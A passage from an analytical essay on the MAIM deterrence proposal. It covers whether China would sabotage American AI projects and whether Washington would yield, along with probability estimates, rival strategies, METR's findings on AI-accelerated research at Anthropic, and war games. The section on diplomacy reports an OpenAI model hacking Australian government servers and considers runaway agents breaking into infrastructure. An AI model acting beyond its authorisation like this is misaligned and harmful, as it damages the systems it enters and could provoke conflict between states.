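Hendrycks and Khoja again answer that a recursion could turn a short lead into an enormous one. A reader's comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that theft is a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This stretches the word too far, because theft leaves the American project running at full speed and so wouldn't count toward the six-month delay that Delaney requires.

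China's hope of catching up seems to be the best reason to doubt that it would maim, particularly since Chinese writers who fear American dominance already recommend trying to catch up. The main weakness of this argument is that China may lack the chips. In a recursion, the amount of research a country can do depends on how many AI researchers it can run at once, and so on its chips. China could steal the best American model and still fall behind because it had too few chips to run it on. If its leaders expected this, waiting would look much less attractive to them. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to maim, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

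Formal studies reach different conclusions. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when the prospect of AGI might lead to preventive war, meaning a war fought now to avoid a worse position later. They find the probability low in absolute terms, but higher when a country is trying to preserve a monopoly than when it is trying to prevent one, which would make the leading country the more likely attacker. However, they study war, and China could do a good deal of sabotage without starting one.

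*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth in the model, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that the countries share, such as misaligned AI.

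This supports the view that China would resort to sabotage, though the support is limited because the model's author chose the payoffs. It gives less support to the claim that MAIM prevents races, because if both countries are sabotaging each other, the threat of sabotage has not restrained them.

### Whether the United States would give way

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that even a believable threat would stop a determined government. They write that if the United States halts its project, it bears "essentially the same costs" as if China had sabotaged it. The United States loses the program either way, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

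Suppose, for illustration, that Washington values success at 100 and stopping at 0, and would lose 10 in wasted money and damage if sabotage worked. If sabotage works with probability *p*, continuing is worthwhile on average when (1 − *p*) × 100 is greater than *p* × 10. The threat of sabotage would therefore deter Washington only if *p* were above about 91%. If China also threatened wider harm that raised the loss to 100, any probability above 50% would be enough.

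Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion using deterrence theory, which distinguishes denial (convincing a rival that it will fail) from punishment (making it suffer even if it succeeds). MAIM is mostly denial. MIRI argues that if sabotage only delays a project, China would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be far more dangerous. Abecassis concedes that governments are often risk-averse and might give up a project that has a good chance of being sabotaged, even when going ahead would be better on average.

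Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that presses on. China could object most strongly to the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, and so push American developers toward safer ones. The United States would also have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, leaving less for research. If it ignored every warning, China would at least know that warnings alone would not stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a government that expected these consequences would pursue dominance at any cost.

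The reply's strongest point is about risky methods. Stopping would be as bad for the United States as being sabotaged only if China demanded that the whole program stop. If China objects only to fully automated research, the United States can comply and keep its laboratories, its chips and most of the economic benefits. But a narrow demand requires a limit that both governments can recognize, which raises the earlier difficulty again. Washington would also have to believe that China was observing the same limit. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate.

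American politics could push a president either to give in to a Chinese threat or to resist it. Delaney thinks the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance through AI, and notes that a president could slow down and cite safety concerns. But giving in would look weak, and Washington might not believe the next threat because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

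### Delaney's estimate

Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that the first premise is true, that China will expect to be disempowered. If China does expect this, Delaney thinks there is a 60% chance that it will maim, and if it maims, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that maiming or the threat of it delays American AI by six months or more.

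These figures are one researcher's judgments, and readers may well disagree with the first, the probability that China understands the threat. Changing it to 0.4 gives a result of about 14%, and changing it to 0.9 gives about 32%. So even if China almost certainly understands the threat, the forecast is more likely to be wrong than right, provided the other two figures stay the same.

The premises probably depend on each other. Delaney treats them as largely independent, but also says that how far China escalates will depend on how convinced it is of the danger. RAND's research supports this, finding that preventive attacks are most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country's lead to last (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). A China that only half believed in the danger would be less willing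 to run risks. If the first premise had a probability of 0.4, the second might also fall to 0.4, and the overall probability would be about 10%. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, it would be about 40%.

The third premise is also linked to the others. Delaney notes that China is less likely to maim if it expects the United States to retaliate forcefully. Whatever convinces Beijing that superintelligence will decide everything may also convince Washington, and that would make the United States less willing to give it up.

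Delaney's 25% is the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then backs down. It leaves out cases in which the attack causes a six-month delay but Washington does not back down. The second premise already includes that delay, so the chance of it on Delaney's figures is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% also leaves out the preferred outcome in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to attack.

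### What the doubters propose instead

Several of MAIM's critics want the United States to reduce the danger of war without relying on threats of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and do not aim to win the race or slow it down.

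Rideout assumes that China will hold back from attacking if an attack looks unlikely to be worthwhile. It doesn't require Beijing to believe in superintelligence, trust the United States or agree to anything. But it does depend on China seeing better-protected datacenters as defensive, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Mazarr proposes something similar, called Resilient Equilibrium, but adds mutual restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch Chinese AI closely, keep up with it, and make American society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr thinks this is closer to the logic of MAD, which a standing threat to strike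 first reverses.

Mazarr's plan assumes more about China than Rideout does. It assumes that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and that they don't expect a moment of defeat to be approaching. Mazarr agrees with them because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. He admits that this could all change if a single dramatic threshold appeared. A promise not to attack would then be most needed and also hardest to keep.

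Promises are also hard to believe when one side may soon be strong enough to break them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust each other on this, and for not asking whether a government could deliberately build such trust. A dominant United States might face almost no consequences for breaking a promise, and its leaders or their intentions could change once dominance was within reach. Patell and Guest consider public commitments, rules written into AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and limits on who in government may use the systems. They concede that none of these would fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States could and would crush it.

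They expect China to be much less certain than that. It may doubt that AI can produce such dominance, that the United States is close to it, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Modest reassurance might then keep China from attacking. This argument fits the mixed opinion in China better than a plan that requires Beijing to be certain of all three. It also counts against trying to alarm China about American dominance, since that would remove the doubts that make reassurance possible.

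## What China has done so far and what war games add

China's restraint so far is informative only if an American project has come close to provoking a response. "Superintelligence Strategy" draws its main red line at AI research done without people, and American laboratories still depend on people. But over the past year they have moved toward that line faster than many specialists expected.

### How close the laboratories are to a recursion

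Staff from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

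The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2, so AI would be multiplying Anthropic's progress by roughly 1.7.

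Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, while a good deal of research doesn't have them.

OpenAI published its own figures two weeks later in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI describes humans as "still central" to AI development.

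Neither company has a recursion in the paper's sense, because AI that helps human researchers doesn't count. This distinction makes some mathematical sense. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the laboratory would go twice as fast, and if AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The speed of the people would stop being a limit only if AI did all the work, which would leave computing power as the main constraint. But a laboratory going ten times as fast would still be permitted, even though it should worry China.

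Well-informed people have disagreed about when a laboratory crosses a line. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. That same week, Anthropic still said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the company said it had done so, because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it "plausible" that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold,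 though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic wrote these thresholds itself and gave METR unusual access to its data, whereas an analyst in Beijing has much less information.

Released products reveal little about a lab's progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

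The main finding, though, is public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported it the same day. As long as the companies allow them, voluntary reports like METR's could give China some of the information that "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes to get from inspections.

China may not have long to decide what it thinks. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. These forecasts could easily be off by years, but if they are roughly right, the paper's prediction about China will soon be tested.

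### Competing, copying and spying

Much of what China has visibly done since the start of 2025 looks like competition. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and Alibaba and Moonshot have also released strong open models. These releases make it harder for an American company to monopolize AI. They also let American laboratories study and reuse Chinese work, which would be odd for Beijing to allow if its priority were slowing them down.

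Chinese companies have also learned from American models more directly. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Such copying gives China some interest in American progress, since a company that learns from American models gains little if their development stops.

China has responded to American chip controls mostly with regulatory and commercial measures. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. That October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking equipment. It suspended most of these controls within weeks, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea.

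The rare-earth controls are the most relevant of these measures to MAIM, because they could have slowed American AI without a cyberattack, by disrupting its fragile chip supply chain. But China used them as leverage in a trade dispute and gave them up for trade concessions. It didn't make them conditional on what American laboratories were building.

Some reported Chinese hacking is spying, and some is closer to sabotage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations. That was spying, and it relied on a working American model. The Volt Typhoon campaign is closer to sabotage. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water, transportation and communications companies so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. If the agencies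 are right, China has prepared to damage systems that datacenters rely on, but the agencies were describing a military crisis, and the preparations began before anyone had proposed MAIM.

METR's figures also make it unlikely that China secretly caused Delaney's six-month delay at Anthropic, since the company was doubling its pace at the time. Smaller acts of sabotage, such as spoiling an occasional training run, could have gone unnoticed.

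### Diplomacy and runaway agents

The US and China agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xi visited the White House in September with AI on the agenda (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*), and a meeting in Shenzhen followed in November.

Talks don't count much against MAIM, since rivals who threaten each other also negotiate. China's requests in those talks would be more informative. If it mainly asks for chips and a voice in setting standards, it is probably treating AI as a trade and status issue. A private demand for limits on automated AI research would be the best evidence yet that Beijing has something like the paper's red line in mind.

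On the second day of Xi's visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. *US v China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Cory Alpert, says this shows how badly the US and China need guard rails, and warns that an AI system could start a war nobody wanted.

The incident complicates deterrence based on sabotage, because an attack by an AI acting without orders may look from outside just like an attack by a government. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe Washington's explanation, and it would be less inclined to if it already expected sabotage. A real saboteur could also blame a runaway model.

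### War games

War games can put players in situations that haven't happened yet, but their value as evidence about China depends heavily on who plays China and what the rules assume.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises built around a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players recommend how the American government should respond to a Chinese AGI program. This is the Manhattan Project example with the countries swapped, so it gives no direct evidence about Beijing. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

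That fits Burdette and Demelash's findings on preventive attack. It also suggests that a government may not have a single view of the danger. If people advising one government can't agree on what AGI is, China's leaders may not agree either, and those who want to wait could easily make their case.

A game about Taiwan bears more on whether the United States would back down. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compares human players acting as the US National Security Council with an AI in the same role. The humans kept raising the stakes and signaling their willingness to confront China, while the AI tried to limit the confrontation. Real officials who behaved like the human players would not readily give up an AI project under threat. However, Americans also played China, and the report warns of possible mirror imaging, the mistake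 of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Players also know that nobody will die, which makes it easier to take risks.

Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door simulation in which the American team believed it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team took its actions as preparations for combat. This is one episode, but it bears directly on the escalation ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy". If teams in a simulation can misread restraint this badly, it seems optimistic to expect governments to interpret damage to a datacenter correctly.

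A game designed to test MAIM would need specialists on Chinese politics to play China, preferably including some who are Chinese. The organizers also shouldn't tell them that superintelligence is real and close, because whether China would believe this is what is most in doubt. They could instead give the players the kind of evidence Beijing has, such as a redacted METR report, some satellite pictures and a boastful post from an American company. Repeating the game with different players would show how often they noticed a threat and what they did about it.

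### Why China might be holding back

American AI has kept accelerating without any obvious Chinese attempt to stop it. There are several possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about what will happen as the laboratories approach full automation.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of sabotage restrains the United States | Washington or the companies limit automated research, and their records give Chinese sabotage as a reason |
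| Nobody has crossed China's red line | Chinese warnings become sharper, and small acts of sabotage follow |
| China doubts that superintelligence would be decisive | Chinese policy barely changes, even after a laboratory fully automates its research |
| China sees the danger but fears retaliation | Alarm, urgent demands for limits and a scramble for chips, but no attack |
| China is sabotaging American AI in secret | Investigators trace failed training runs to deliberate tampering |

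The first explanation looks the weakest at present. Anthropic and OpenAI are automating their research about as fast as they can and publishing figures on their progress, which companies wouldn't do if they expected a foreign power to wreck the project. They may hold back later, but they have shown little sign of it yet.

It is much harder to tell whether China has a red line that hasn't been crossed or simply doesn't believe in superintelligence, because in either case it would do nothing until a laboratory automates its research. What Chinese spies look for might reveal the difference sooner. If China mainly wants to catch up, they will go after model weights and training methods. If it has a red line at automated AI research, they will also need to learn how much of the research AI is doing and how many decisions people still make. American counterintelligence may be able to tell what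 the spies are after, but it is unlikely to publish the answer.

Fear of retaliation should be easier to recognize, because a government that is frightened but unwilling to attack has good reason to complain. But it could complain privately, through the new dialogue, and the public record would then look much as it does now.

Secret sabotage is hard to rule out because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a company that found tampering might not want to tell its investors. Outside reviewers with the kind of access METR had could check for tampering. They would need permission to report what they found, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies will not give that permission easily.
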